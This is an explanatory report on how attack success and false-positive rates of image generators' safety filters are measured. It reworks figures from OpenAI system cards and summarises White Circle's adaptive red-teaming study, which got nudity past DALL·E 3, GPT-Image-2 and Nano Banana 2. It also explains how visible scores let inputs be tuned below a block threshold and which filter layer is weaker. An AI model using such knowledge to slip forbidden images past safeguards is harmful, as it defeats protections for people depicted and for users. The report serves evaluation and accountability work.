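# Reporting attack success and false-positive rates for image generator safety filters

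## How image safety filters work and how their errors are counted

An image generator is an AI model that makes a picture from a written request (a prompt) or alters a picture that the user uploads. Companies such as OpenAI and Google run these models as online services, under policies that forbid some kinds of pictures, such as sexual images of children or nude images of real people who never agreed to them. The companies enforce these policies with safety filters, software that checks a request or a finished picture and blocks what the policy forbids.

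Filters mistakenly let through some forbidden pictures and block some requests that the policy allows. Even a low rate of either mistake affects many pictures. OpenAI says its image models produce more than 3 billion images a week, though The Next Web noted in September 2026 that nobody independent had audited that figure. Errors on 1% of those images would mean more than 30 million mistakes a week.

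Several groups use these error rates. Developers use them to choose between versions of a filter and to decide whether a model is ready for release. Firms that build products on someone else's generator use them to pick a filter setting. Illustrators want to know how often the service will refuse ordinary work, auditors want to check a company's claims, and regulators want to know whether a legally required safeguard works. Developers care about wrongful blocks as well as misses. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, posted by OpenAI's model-behaviour lead in the week ChatGPT gained its 4o image generator, describes the aim of moving from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to narrower rules about real-world harm.

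### One request, layer by layer

Suppose someone making a poster for an amateur production of *Macbeth* asks ChatGPT for a bloody dagger and a castle at night, and uploads a photograph of the lead actor to put in the foreground. No sensible policy forbids this, but the request includes blood, a weapon and a real person's face, so it could trigger a filter at every layer of the system.

In ChatGPT, the first safeguard is the language model the user talks to, which passes requests on to the image generator and can decline to do so. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a document describing the released model's safeguards and test results, lists such refusals among the safeguards. It also lists rewriting, in which ChatGPT removed the names of public figures and described branded objects in generic terms before passing a request on. The chat model can therefore alter a request without refusing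 it, which leaves no refusal to count.

Next, a prompt filter checks the words of the request before the generator draws anything. The crudest kind is a list of forbidden words. The keyword filter in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark for image safety, has 20 terms for weapons and conflict, 202 for political figures and 440 for logos. A list that includes "blood" blocks the *Macbeth* poster every time.

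A text classifier is less literal. It converts the prompt into a list of numbers with CLIP, a model that places texts and pictures of similar meaning close together, and uses those numbers to decide whether the prompt looks risky. OpenAI now uses language models for this. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, one check runs before the request reaches the image system, and a "safety reasoning model", which OpenAI trains to weigh a prompt's intent against its policies, checks the text again afterwards.

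OpenAI checks the actor's uploaded photograph on its own and also checks it together with the prompt to catch malicious edits. The combined check is needed because an ordinary photograph of a person and a short editing instruction may each look innocent, with their purpose clear only when they are seen together. For the poster, the combined check covers the actor's face and the request for a murder scene.

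If nothing has stopped the request, it reaches the generator, whose training is also a safety layer, put in place long before the request arrived. Developers remove explicit pictures from the training data so that the model is worse at drawing them. The builders of *MONET* (2026), a large set of captioned web pictures for training image generators, removed any picture that at least one of three detectors flagged as sexual. This took out 1.19 million images, including, as they accept, some harmless ones. Developers can also train the model's behaviour. In the "thinking" mode described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the model learns to turn a hostile request into a safe picture. The result is awkward to classify later because no filter acts and nothing forbidden appears.

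The output filter checks the finished image before the user sees it. It is the only layer that examines the image itself, which is what the policy is mostly about. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI built an output filter from CLIP's image encoder and a small model that turned the encoder's output into a safety score. Some images had only a small offensive area, so the filter could score three overlapping crops of an image and keep the highest score. Output filters also catch unsafe images that the user didn't ask for. Early versions of DALL·E 3, for example, sometimes drew suggestive images in response to innocent prompts.

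Services differ in what they return when they block a picture. Google's Imagen image models, since deprecated with shutdown from June 2026 according to Google's *FirebaseAILogic Framework Reference*, omitted blocked pictures from the reply by default. In an example from Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, a customer asks for four pictures and gets two. An evaluator would record this as one success when counting requests but as a 50% block rate when counting pictures. OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation* says that the response to a blocked request may include the stage of the block (input or output) and a coarse category such as "violence", but never the classifier's score.

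A picture must pass every filter layer, so adding a layer reduces the number of forbidden requests missed but increases the number of harmless ones blocked. As a hypothetical example, if two filters each catch 80% of forbidden requests and wrongly block 0.5% of harmless ones, and their errors are unrelated, together they miss 20% of 20%, or 4%, of forbidden requests. They catch the other 96% and wrongly block about 1% of harmless requests. In real systems the errors are unlikely to be unrelated, since a picture that is hard for one classifier is probably hard for another, so the second filter adds less than in this example. When OpenAI (2025) added chat-model refusals to the other filters on its 4o image generator, its score for avoiding forbidden output rose from 0.955 to 0.971, but its score for not refusing permitted requests fell from 0.941 to 0.856.

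### Scores and thresholds

Many filters use a classifier to give each request or picture a score, then block whatever scores above a chosen threshold. OpenAI's guide to its moderation models, which other companies can use to build filters, describes a score from 0 to 1 for each category of harm. In its example, a single frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. A filter with a threshold of 0.7 blocks that frame, and one with a threshold of 0.9 lets it pass.

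The classifier is correct here, since the frame does contain violence. Whether the block is a mistake depends on the policy, and most people would want a policy that allows war films. OpenAI tells its customers to use the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block.

Forbidden pictures tend to score high and harmless ones low, but the two groups overlap. Battle scenes, medical drawings, classical nudes and the *Macbeth* poster all fall in the overlap. Lowering the threshold makes the filter catch more forbidden pictures but also block more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a classifier that separates the two groups better.

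Developers and their customers do change filter thresholds. For its Gemini models, Google's *Safety and content filters* lists settings that run from "block low and above", the strictest, through "block only high" to "off". Similar names can mean different things across services. Google's setting with "low" in its name filters the most, while the "low" setting in OpenAI's image service filters less than the default. OpenAI also wrote that it had "lowered the threshold" on its broad filters for DALL·E 3's training data, meaning that they removed fewer pictures. It did this because the stricter filters had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which biased the model against drawing women.

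A threshold may also need to change when the classifier is updated. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns that rules built on its scores "may need recalibration over time". An error rate therefore applies to one version of a classifier at one threshold under one policy, and a published rate that leaves out any of these is hard to reuse. A score of zero can also mean that a category was not checked. OpenAI's service checks some categories, including hate, only in text, and returns 0 for them when it receives an image alone.

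### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Whatever its layers and thresholds, a filter can do one of four things with an item: block a forbidden item, let the user see a forbidden item, let the user see a harmless item, or block a harmless item. The developer's own policy defines "forbidden" and "harmless", so two companies can classify the same picture differently.

Developers and researchers calculate all the rates they publish from counts like these, and the rates differ in their numerators and denominators.

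| Rate | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | forbidden items that the filter blocks | all forbidden items |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | harmless items that the filter blocks | all harmless items |
| Precision | forbidden items that the filter blocks | all items that the filter blocks |
| Over-refusal rate | permitted requests that any part of the system refuses | all permitted requests |
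| Bypass rate | attack prompts that pass a filter, whatever picture results | all attack prompts sent to that filter |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | attack attempts that end in a forbidden picture | all attack attempts |
| Unsafe-shown rate | test requests that end with a forbidden picture reaching the user | all test requests |

People often confuse recall and precision, which share a numerator. Recall is the share of forbidden items that the filter blocked, and precision is the share of blocked items that were forbidden. FPR and over-refusal are also related, but FPR describes one filter, while over-refusal describes the whole system, including the chat model. A service with an excellent output filter can still refuse to make the *Macbeth* poster if its chat model declines the request because of the dagger.

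An "item" can mean a request or a picture, and the choice can change whether a block counts as an error. If an innocent prompt yields a suggestive picture and the output filter blocks it, the filter has judged the picture correctly, but the block is a false positive when counted by requests because the user's request was permitted. Conversely, OpenAI found while building the DALL·E 3 filter that prompts its text classifier had flagged as unsafe could still produce safe images.

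Attack success rate (ASR) needs the most care. An attack, or jailbreak, is a request designed to get a forbidden picture past the safeguards. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define ASR for generative AI in general as the fraction of attacks that a person or program judged successful. They point out that the name is misleading because researchers mostly count goals reached rather than successful attacks, so a tester who allows more tries per goal gets a higher rate from the same system.

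Even a test with only one try per prompt can give several different numbers. In an invented example, a tester sends 1,000 attack prompts to an image service. The prompt filter stops 600 and passes 400. From those 400, the generator makes 200 harmless pictures and 200 forbidden ones. The output filter blocks 180 of the forbidden pictures, and the other 20 reach the tester.

The prompt filter's bypass rate is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. The output filter's recall is 180 out of 200, or 90%, so its miss rate is 10%. The ASR is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%, and because every request in the test was an attack, the unsafe-shown rate is also 2%. If the generator were an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its files, a researcher could run it with the prompt filter but without the output filter. All 200 forbidden pictures would then count as successes, and the ASR would be 20%. A headline could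 therefore accurately give 40%, 20%, 10% or 2%, depending on which rate it reported and whether the output filter was running.

Somebody also has to decide which pictures were forbidden, and that judge (a person, a classifier or another AI model) makes mistakes like any filter. Chouldechova and Cooper's paper gives the size of the distortion, on the assumption of one try per goal and a judge that errs at a constant rate:

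measured ASR = (judge's recall × true ASR) + (judge's FPR × (1 − true ASR))

If the true ASR is 2%, as in the invented test, and the judge recognises 95% of forbidden pictures and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones, the measured ASR is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98, or about 4.8%. More than half of the apparent successes are the judge's errors. When the true rate is low, as developers hope, the published number reflects the judge's false positives more than the filter's performance.

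By the same formula, judge errors can distort comparisons between systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, exactly half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly misses on the other, so the measured attack success rates are 60% and 46% respectively.

### A million requests

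The rates also look different when harmless requests outnumber forbidden ones, as they surely do on any popular service. In an invented example, a service receives 1,000,000 requests, and the base rate, the share that are forbidden, is 0.5%. The filter has a recall of 96% and an FPR of 1%, the figures that the two stacked filters reached earlier.

| | Blocked | Shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 4,800 | 200 | 5,000 |
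| Harmless | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| Total | 14,750 | 985,250 | 1,000,000 |

The filter misses 200 forbidden requests and blocks 9,950 harmless ones. Only 4,800 of its 14,750 blocks are correct, so its precision is 32.5%. A company that suspended accounts after one block would mostly suspend people who had asked for something the policy allows.

Nothing in "96% recall, 1% false positives" prepares a reader for that. The cause is the base rate: 1% of a very large number of harmless requests is more than 96% of a small number of forbidden ones. In general,

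precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate))

With recall and FPR fixed, precision follows the base rate wherever it goes.

| Share of requests that are forbidden | Forbidden requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 480 | 9,995 | 4.6% |
| 0.5% | 4,800 | 9,950 | 32.5% |
| 5% | 48,000 | 9,500 | 83.5% |
| 50% | 480,000 | 5,000 | 99.0% |

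A developer can estimate the base rate from its own traffic, but an outsider usually can't, and so can't work out what share of the blocks were correct from a published recall and FPR.

Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is no help either. The filter in the example is right about 99.0% of the time, but a filter that blocked nothing would be right 99.5% of the time, because 99.5% of the requests are harmless.

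Suppose the developer finds 200 misses too many and lowers the threshold, which raises recall to 99% and FPR to 3% (again invented). The filter now misses 50 forbidden requests, 150 fewer than before, and blocks 29,850 harmless ones, 19,900 more than before. That is about 133 more wrongful blocks for each additional forbidden request caught. Whether this tradeoff is acceptable depends on the content, since nearly everyone would accept it to stop sexual images of children and hardly anyone would accept it to stop cartoon gore.

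A filter that blocks every request has a recall of 100%, and one that blocks none has an FPR of zero, so neither rate is very informative alone. A reader needs both rates, measured on the same version of the filter at the same threshold, and some idea of the base rate.

Tests made up only of hostile prompts can't measure the FPR, because they contain no harmless requests and leave the "Harmless" row of the million-request table empty. Precision is automatically 100%, however many harmless requests the filter would block in ordinary use. OpenAI's evaluation for ChatGPT Images 2.5 is a test of this type. It sorts results into safe pictures, blocked pictures and unsafe pictures that would have reached the user, and OpenAI says the prompts do not represent ordinary traffic. A regulator can learn something from such a test about forbidden pictures that get through, but measuring how often requests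 like the theatre group's poster are refused requires sending harmless requests and counting the refusals.

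## What OpenAI and other developers publish in their system cards

OpenAI has published measurements of both forbidden output and wrongful refusals at least once, in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator launched in ChatGPT in March 2025. The card reports two scores, not_unsafe for avoiding forbidden output and not_overrefuse for answering permitted requests. They moved in opposite directions when OpenAI added the chat model's refusals to its other filters.

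OpenAI explained how it built its filters in the 2023 system card for DALL·E 3. Its newer cards focus on forbidden images that get through, and those for Images 2.0 (April 2026) and Images 2.5 (September 2026) contain no figure for permitted requests that the system refuses.

### Images 2.0: one set of misses, two percentages

For Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce pictures that break its policy, across all the categories of harm it tracks, and generated 3,112 pictures from them. An AI judge, which OpenAI calls a grader, gave ten verdicts on each picture, and OpenAI used the consensus. For each picture found to break policy, OpenAI determined whether the image layer and the prompt layer would each have caught it. It repeated the test for thinking mode, in which the model reasons about the request and can search the web before generating a picture.

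| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures in breach, according to the judge | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of those, caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Misses as a share of pictures in breach | 3.9% | 12.5% |
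| Misses as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The 27 missed pictures are 3.9% of the forbidden pictures and 0.87% of all pictures in the test. OpenAI reports the first figure directly and the second as its complement, 99.1% "safe output". The second rate is lower because its denominator also includes the 2,427 pictures that the judge found harmless, even though their prompts sought forbidden content.

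Both percentages are correct, but the 3.9% describes the filters and the 0.87% describes the whole product under this set of attacks. The 0.87% depends heavily on how effective the attacks are. If OpenAI had added another 3,112 prompts that never produced a forbidden picture, the rate would have halved to 0.43% with no change to any filter.

Thinking mode's unsafe-shown rate is practically the same as standard mode's, but its filters missed three times as large a share of the forbidden pictures. Thinking mode redirects many hostile requests towards safe pictures, so fewer forbidden pictures reach the filters. Those that do are probably the less obvious cases, which would explain why the prompt layer caught under half of them. A regulator who required a recall of at least 90% would pass standard mode and fail thinking mode, even though a user was about as likely to receive a forbidden picture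 from either on these prompts.

In the table, the two layers' errors are close to independent on these prompts. In standard mode, the image layer missed 12.7% of forbidden pictures and the prompt layer missed 22.8%. If their errors were unrelated, both layers would miss about 2.9% of the pictures, or 20, and the actual number was 27. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 56, and the actual number was 58. The errors would presumably be less independent if an attacker searched for prompts that fool both layers at once.

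OpenAI could, with little extra work, run both layers over the 2,427 harmless pictures and count the blocks. The result would not be a clean false-positive rate, because the requests behind those pictures were hostile. But it would show whether the filter blocks something like 2% of them or half, which the published table does not.

Every result in the table depends on the judge. Taking ten verdicts evens out random variation between runs, but not errors the model makes consistently. OpenAI does not state the judge's recall or false-positive rate, how often it agrees with people, or whether "consensus" means six of ten verdicts or all ten. OpenAI also does not say how closely the judge resembles the safety reasoning model that filters the images. If the two are similar, they will often miss the same unsafe images, and the table will count those images as safe.

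OpenAI publishes even less about its biological filter. An expert in bioweapons found that, in limited cases, Images 2.0 drew pictures accurate enough to help a novice with harmful tasks, so OpenAI wrote a special policy for such pictures and tested its monitor on 772 of them. It reports only that recall and precision were "comparable" to those of its text systems. Precision is meaningful only if the test also included harmless pictures, and OpenAI does not mention any. The Images 2.5 card repeats the claim without giving the number of pictures tested.

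### How much 27 failures can tell

If OpenAI wrote another 3,112 prompts of the same kind, it might count 20 misses, or 35. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true rates that fit the observed count. The usual choice is a 95% interval. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

For rare failures a rough version needs only a square root: take the count, plus or minus twice its square root. Twice the square root of 27 is about 10, so the range is 17 to 37 failures, or 0.5% to 1.2%. A more accurate method, Wilson's, uses the observed rate p, the number of tests n and z = 1.96:

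interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 27 of 3,112 it gives about 0.6% to 1.3%. That is a fairly wide range for a figure printed to two significant digits.

The same formula helps to separate real differences from noise. It gives a miss rate among forbidden pictures of 2.7% to 5.7% in standard mode and 9.8% to 15.8% in thinking mode. These ranges are far apart, so the filters did catch a smaller share in thinking mode. The ranges for the unsafe-shown rate, 0.6% to 1.3% in standard mode and about 0.65% to 1.1% in thinking mode, overlap almost completely, so that difference could be noise.

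The thinking-mode intervals are too narrow because the formula assumes that every test is independent. OpenAI's first pass in thinking mode produced so few forbidden pictures that the company ran the same prompts again to better estimate recall. The 6,944 attempts are 2.23 times the number of prompts, so some prompts must have been tried more often than others. A prompt that fails once is more likely to fail again, so the intervals should be wider if the 58 failures came from a dozen prompts than if they came from 58 different ones. OpenAI doesn't report how many prompts produced the failures.

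It also doesn't report how many prompts got a forbidden picture through at least once, which is the relevant figure for anyone worried about a user who keeps retrying. Repeated runs provide the data needed to calculate it.

### Images 2.5: better statistics, fewer counts

For Images 2.5, OpenAI replaced the layer-by-layer table with three outcomes that add up to 100%. It tested two versions of the model, Sunburst and Flare, and used Images 2.0 as the baseline.

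| | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 (baseline) | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

OpenAI labels both "safe" and "blocked" as "higher is better", but the two labels can't quite both be right, because a model that generates more safe images leaves the filters less to block. The last column is the most important one in the table.

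OpenAI checked the differences with a McNemar test, which suits experiments where two systems receive the same prompts. The test uses only the prompts on which the systems had different outcomes. If neither system is better, these differences should split about evenly between the two directions, and the test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. OpenAI marks a difference when that probability is below 5%. It marks several for safe and blocked pictures but none for unsafe pictures shown, so the improvement from 1.64% to 1.09% could be due to chance.

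OpenAI also acknowledges that it did not adjust for multiple comparisons. Ten rows, two models and three outcomes make 60 tests, of which about three would look significant by chance alone. OpenAI marks twelve as significant, so probably not all of them are due to chance.

The card's other stated limits are sensible: the automatic labels may be wrong, the number of prompts varies between policies, and the results hold only for one fixed set of attacks on one configuration of model and safeguards. But the card doesn't give the number of prompts, either in total or for each policy.

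The number of prompts in each row can mostly be inferred from the percentages. In the extremism row, the Images 2.0 baseline has 76.9% safe, 20.5% blocked and 2.56% shown. The smallest group of prompts that can produce those three figures is 39, split 30, 8 and 1. The Sunburst and Flare figures in that row also fit 39. Larger multiples such as 78 would fit too, so 39 is inferred rather than disclosed. For every policy, the table uses the smallest number of prompts that reproduces all nine percentages in the row. The counts are calculated, and the percentages in brackets are OpenAI's.

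| Policy area | Implied prompts | Unsafe shown, Sunburst | Unsafe shown, Flare | Unsafe shown, Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 193 | 1 (0.52%) | 2 (1.04%) | 4 (2.07%) |
| Hate | 555 | 2 (0.36%) | 2 (0.36%) | 2 (0.36%) |
| Violence and gore | 467 | 3 (0.64%) | 9 (1.93%) | 9 (1.93%) |
| Extremism | 39 | 0 (0.00%) | 0 (0.00%) | 1 (2.56%) |
| Self-harm | 265 | 3 (1.13%) | 3 (1.13%) | 4 (1.51%) |
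| Political | 282 | 1 (0.35%) | 2 (0.71%) | 3 (1.06%) |
| Abuse | 118 | 2 (1.69%) | 3 (2.54%) | 3 (2.54%) |
| Wrongdoing | 245 | 7 (2.86%) | 8 (3.27%) | 6 (2.45%) |
| Other | 913 | 15 (1.64%) | 14 (1.53%) | 19 (2.08%) |

With the counts in view, the fall in extremism from 2.56% to 0.00% is a single picture.

Zero failures do not mean a zero rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

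upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 39 prompts, the bound is about 7%. A system that lets through one extremist picture in every 14 attempts would have a 5% chance of completing this test without a failure. For 78 prompts, the bound would be just under 4%.

The 3/n rule also shows how hard it is to demonstrate that failures are rare in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports output of 4 billion images a week. If an auditor drew a random sample of 10,000 of those images and found nothing forbidden, the upper bound would be 0.03%, which still allows up to 1.2 million forbidden images a week.

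In the wrongdoing row, both new models did slightly worse than Images 2.0, and OpenAI notes that such minor regressions are not statistically significant. This is also weak reassurance, because the counts are small. With 245 prompts, even a doubling from 6 failures to 12 would not have been significant, assuming the two systems failed on entirely different prompts.

How much the filters have to do also varies widely by policy. On sexual prompts, Sunburst drew a safe picture only 10.4% of the time, so nearly all the protection came from blocking, and by the implied counts one picture in 173 got past. On wrongdoing prompts, the model drew something safe 87% of the time, but 7 of the 32 attempts that needed blocking got through, or 22%, with an interval of 11% to 39%. OpenAI's "blocked" column may include some requests that would have led to a harmless picture, in which case the true miss rates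 are higher. The overall figure of 1.09% combines results as different as these, so it depends on the mix of prompts chosen for the test.

### Why Images 2.0 has two scores

OpenAI's April system card implies an unsafe-shown rate of 0.87% for Images 2.0, and its September card gives 1.64% for what OpenAI calls the same system. OpenAI does not explain the difference.

OpenAI probably used the same prompts in April and September, so different prompts are unlikely to explain the change in results. The September percentages for the whole test fit a total of 3,112 prompts, the same number as in April, with 34 failures for Sunburst, 44 for Flare and 51 for Images 2.0. (The policy rows add up to 3,077, so 35 prompts may have no policy label.) Other totals fit too, but OpenAI is unlikely to have written a new set of the same size. If it did reuse them, Images 2.0 went from 27 failures to 51 on the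 same test. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred repeats.

So something else probably changed. The judge or the policy it applied may have become stricter, which would put more pictures in breach, including some that the filters weren't built to catch. The share of attempts that ended either blocked or unsafe rose from 22.0% to 24.7%, which could reflect a stricter judge or a change in how OpenAI counts blocked requests. The filters may also have changed. OpenAI says it updates them continuously, so "Images 2.0" in September may not have run with April's safeguards. The September card also doesn't specify which mode of Images 2.0 was the baseline.

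OpenAI could resolve most of the uncertainty about comparing its April and September figures by running the September judge on the April images and publishing the results. Without that, only comparisons within a single card are reliable, because both systems presumably faced the same prompts and judge.

The McNemar result also limits how many failures the two systems can have shared. If Images 2.0 failed on 51 prompts and Sunburst on 34, and the test found no significant difference, they had fewer than ten failures in common. With more overlap, the prompts where they differed would have split more unevenly, and OpenAI would have had to mark the difference as significant. So Sunburst did not fail on more than 40 of the prompts that Images 2.0 failed on, and most of Sunburst's failures were new. This looks more like a small chance of failure on each of many prompts than a fixed list of hard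 prompts that OpenAI is working through.

### Images 2.6 and the trend that may not exist

OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026. According to Arab48's *تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), the accompanying system card describes a test with 3,077 difficult prompts, in which unsafe images got past the safeguards 1.72% of the time for the new Sunburst and 2.14% for the new Flare. OpenAI found no statistically significant overall difference from the Images 2.5 models and cautioned that the test does not measure how often prohibited images reach real users. The article gives no over-refusal figure.

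OpenAI again published the number of prompts, 3,077, which equals the sum of the implied counts for Images 2.5. The test may therefore be largely the same one OpenAI used in September.

OpenAI's own comparisons of Sunburst 2.5 with Images 2.0, and of Sunburst 2.6 with 2.5, show no significant change in failure rate, although the headline rates in the cards on its *Deployment safety* page roughly double in under seven months. Those rates are 0.87% for standard-mode Images 2.0, 1.09% for Sunburst 2.5 and 1.72% for Sunburst 2.6. The side-by-side comparisons are more trustworthy because the test itself seems to have changed between cards. But if each version is compared only with the one before, small deteriorations could add up without any one being large enough to flag. Retesting the same old version every time, with the same judge, would reveal the cumulative change.

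Images 2.6 can also make short animations (GIFs), so an evaluator has to decide whether a GIF with one violating frame out of forty counts as one failure or a fortieth of one. OpenAI acknowledges that an animation can break the rules through its movement or the order of its frames even when every frame is acceptable, and that such violations are still hard to detect. In some cases it has applied stricter limits to GIFs than to still pictures. Stricter limits normally lead to more refusals of harmless requests, so an over-refusal figure would have been useful here.

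### Relative scores and open weights

In the model cards for its Gemini 2.5 language models, Google reported automated safety results as changes against an earlier model, without the underlying rates. This is less informative than a percentage with a missing denominator. Relative figures show the direction of change, but a 10% reduction in violations could mean a fall from 50% to 45% or from 1% to 0.9%, so the reader can't tell whether violations are common or rare. The size of the change is also unclear if the card doesn't specify whether 10% means percent or percentage points.

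Black Forest Labs, a German developer, lets people download its open-weight FLUX.2 dev model and run it themselves, so the filters depend on who hosts it. A single unsafe-shown rate would describe one host at most. It is more useful to report two rates, one for the model alone and one with the recommended filters on. OpenAI's April table has both. The judge found 22.0% of standard-mode pictures in breach before filtering, and 0.87% of all pictures were in breach and still got past the filters. The first figure, 25 times the second, would be the relevant one for somebody running a similar model without filters.

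### The case for keeping things private

Developers could give good reasons for publishing less. Anyone who knows a filter's threshold and can see its scores can adjust a picture until it scores just below the threshold. A published list of test prompts would include working attacks, and it would spoil the test because anyone could tune a filter to pass it. In some categories, the prompts and pictures are themselves harmful. A company that admits to missing 12.5% of forbidden pictures in one mode also risks bad publicity that a competitor avoids by publishing nothing.

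These arguments support withholding thresholds and hostile prompts, but not the number of prompts, the confidence intervals, the judge's error rates, the date and version of the filter, or the share of harmless requests refused, none of which would help anyone get a forbidden picture. OpenAI's April card gave the counts and showed how often each layer fails, from which an attacker could learn that the prompt layer is the weaker one. The September card dropped both. Security might justify dropping the failure rates, but the counts are no use to an attacker, and a patient reader can work out most of them anyway.

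OpenAI seems willing to publish error rates in at least some cases. Its card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material includes a chapter on how to understand precision in live use (OpenAI, 2026).

The commercial worry is harder to answer because it is partly correct. The first company to publish a full account takes the criticism while the others wait, so no company can fix the problem alone. That is a reason to require the same figures from every company rather than let each choose its own.

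An auditor could see the hostile prompts in confidence, which would also help with a problem that secrecy makes worse. When a developer keeps testing against the same private set, its engineers learn where the filters fail on that set and repair those failures first, so the score can improve faster than the filter does. Outside testers who write their own attacks provide a check on this, and their results can be quite different. EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests* reports that the firm White Circle succeeded in 7.8% of its attempts to get nudity out of Images 2.5 Flare, while 1.04% got through in OpenAI's own sexual-content test.

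## White Circle's outside test of OpenAI and Google image models

White Circle, an AI security company, got its 7.8% figure for Images 2.5 Flare in a retest. Its original study, *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), tested older image generators: OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2 (the model behind Images 2.0), and Google's Nano Banana 2.

White Circle used adaptive testing, in which the attacker changes the prompts after seeing the results. OpenAI's system cards report fixed testing, in which every model gets the same list of prompts. Much of White Circle's paper is about how to judge the pictures, though its attack software got most of the press coverage. Kharlapenko and colleagues argue that researchers have published high attack success rates largely because they trusted bad judges.

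### What counts as a success

The software requested three pictures for each prompt. A prompt succeeded if at least one picture was an explicit violation, and the ASR was the share of prompts that succeeded. The main test covered female nudity, which every service in the study forbids and which people label more consistently than the other content.

White Circle allowed 4,000 picture requests per service. The software could use 2,500 to search for approaches that worked and 1,500 in a second stage limited to the best five. At three requests per prompt, that is at most 833 prompts in the first stage and 500 in the second. An AI judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the pictures, and people then checked the candidates it picked out.

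| Service | Stage | Prompts that succeeded, according to Gemini | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | search | 11.84% | 5.16% |
| DALL·E 3 | second | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | search | 10.28% | 5.72% |
| Nano Banana 2 | second | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 | search | 2.32% | 1.52% |
| GPT-Image-2 | second | 5.06% | 3.27% |

The 13% in the headlines is the confirmed figure for DALL·E 3's second stage. It applies to an attacker who has already prepared, and it excludes the attempts the software discarded while searching. If both stages used their full budgets, pooling them to include that preparation gives about 8% for DALL·E 3 and 2% for GPT-Image-2.

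The confirmed figures may also be too low, because people probably never reviewed the violations that Gemini missed. Gemini caught 70% of the violations in White Circle's labelled DALL·E 3 pictures, and adjusting for that rate would raise 13.3% to about 19% (13.3% / 0.70). This estimate is rough because the 70% applies to single pictures and the 13.3% to prompts with three pictures each.

### How far the labellers agreed

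Members of the author team labelled about 1,300 pictures as "no or weak violation", "borderline" or "explicit", and only "explicit" counted as a violation. When pictures were labelled more than once, three or four people judged each one independently. They had minimal guidance, with no detailed rules or example pictures.

Kharlapenko and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which allows for the agreement that would arise by luck:

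kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means the labellers always agreed, and 0 means they agreed no more often than they would by chance. For example, if chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.5 means they agreed 75% of the time.

For nudity, kappa was between 0.46 and 0.57, depending on the service. On DALL·E 3 pictures, it was 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate. In the invented case, a kappa of 0.24 would mean agreement 62% of the time. Disagreement often comes from context. For example, a red liquid may look like blood until the objects around it suggest something innocent.

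When people disagree this much, a judge that departs from the majority label isn't necessarily wrong. Kharlapenko and colleagues accept that ambiguous pictures explain part of their judge's low precision outside nudity. Two laboratories could also label the same hate pictures differently and get different attack success rates for the same filter. White Circle therefore compared attack methods only on nudity. That seems sensible, although even on nudity the annotators, who were colleagues, agreed only moderately.

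### Judges that miss violations or invent them

White Circle tested the judges used in earlier studies by running them on its labelled pictures. People had found violations in 53 of the 189 DALL·E 3 pictures in the nudity set. The other columns follow from the precision and recall given in the paper.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Pictures flagged | Flagged wrongly | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
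| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.70 | 55 | 18 | 13% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 0.25 | 0.11 | 24 | 18 | 13% |
| InternVL2 | 0.35 | 0.79 | about 120 | about 78 | 57% |
| NudeNet | 0.67 | 0.08 | 6 | 2 | 1.5% |
| Q16-CLIP | 0.27 | 0.57 | about 111 | about 81 | 60% |

NudeNet, a free nudity detector, has the same precision as Gemini, but it flagged only six pictures and found 4 of the 53 violations. A researcher who used it to measure DALL·E 3 would report that its filter almost never fails.

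InternVL2, a general model that answers questions about pictures, found most of the violations but also flagged more than half of the harmless pictures. On GPT-Image-2, it flagged 60 or 61 of the 64 labelled pictures, although only 21 of the 64 were violations. Its precision there was 0.33, about the same as flagging every picture would give.

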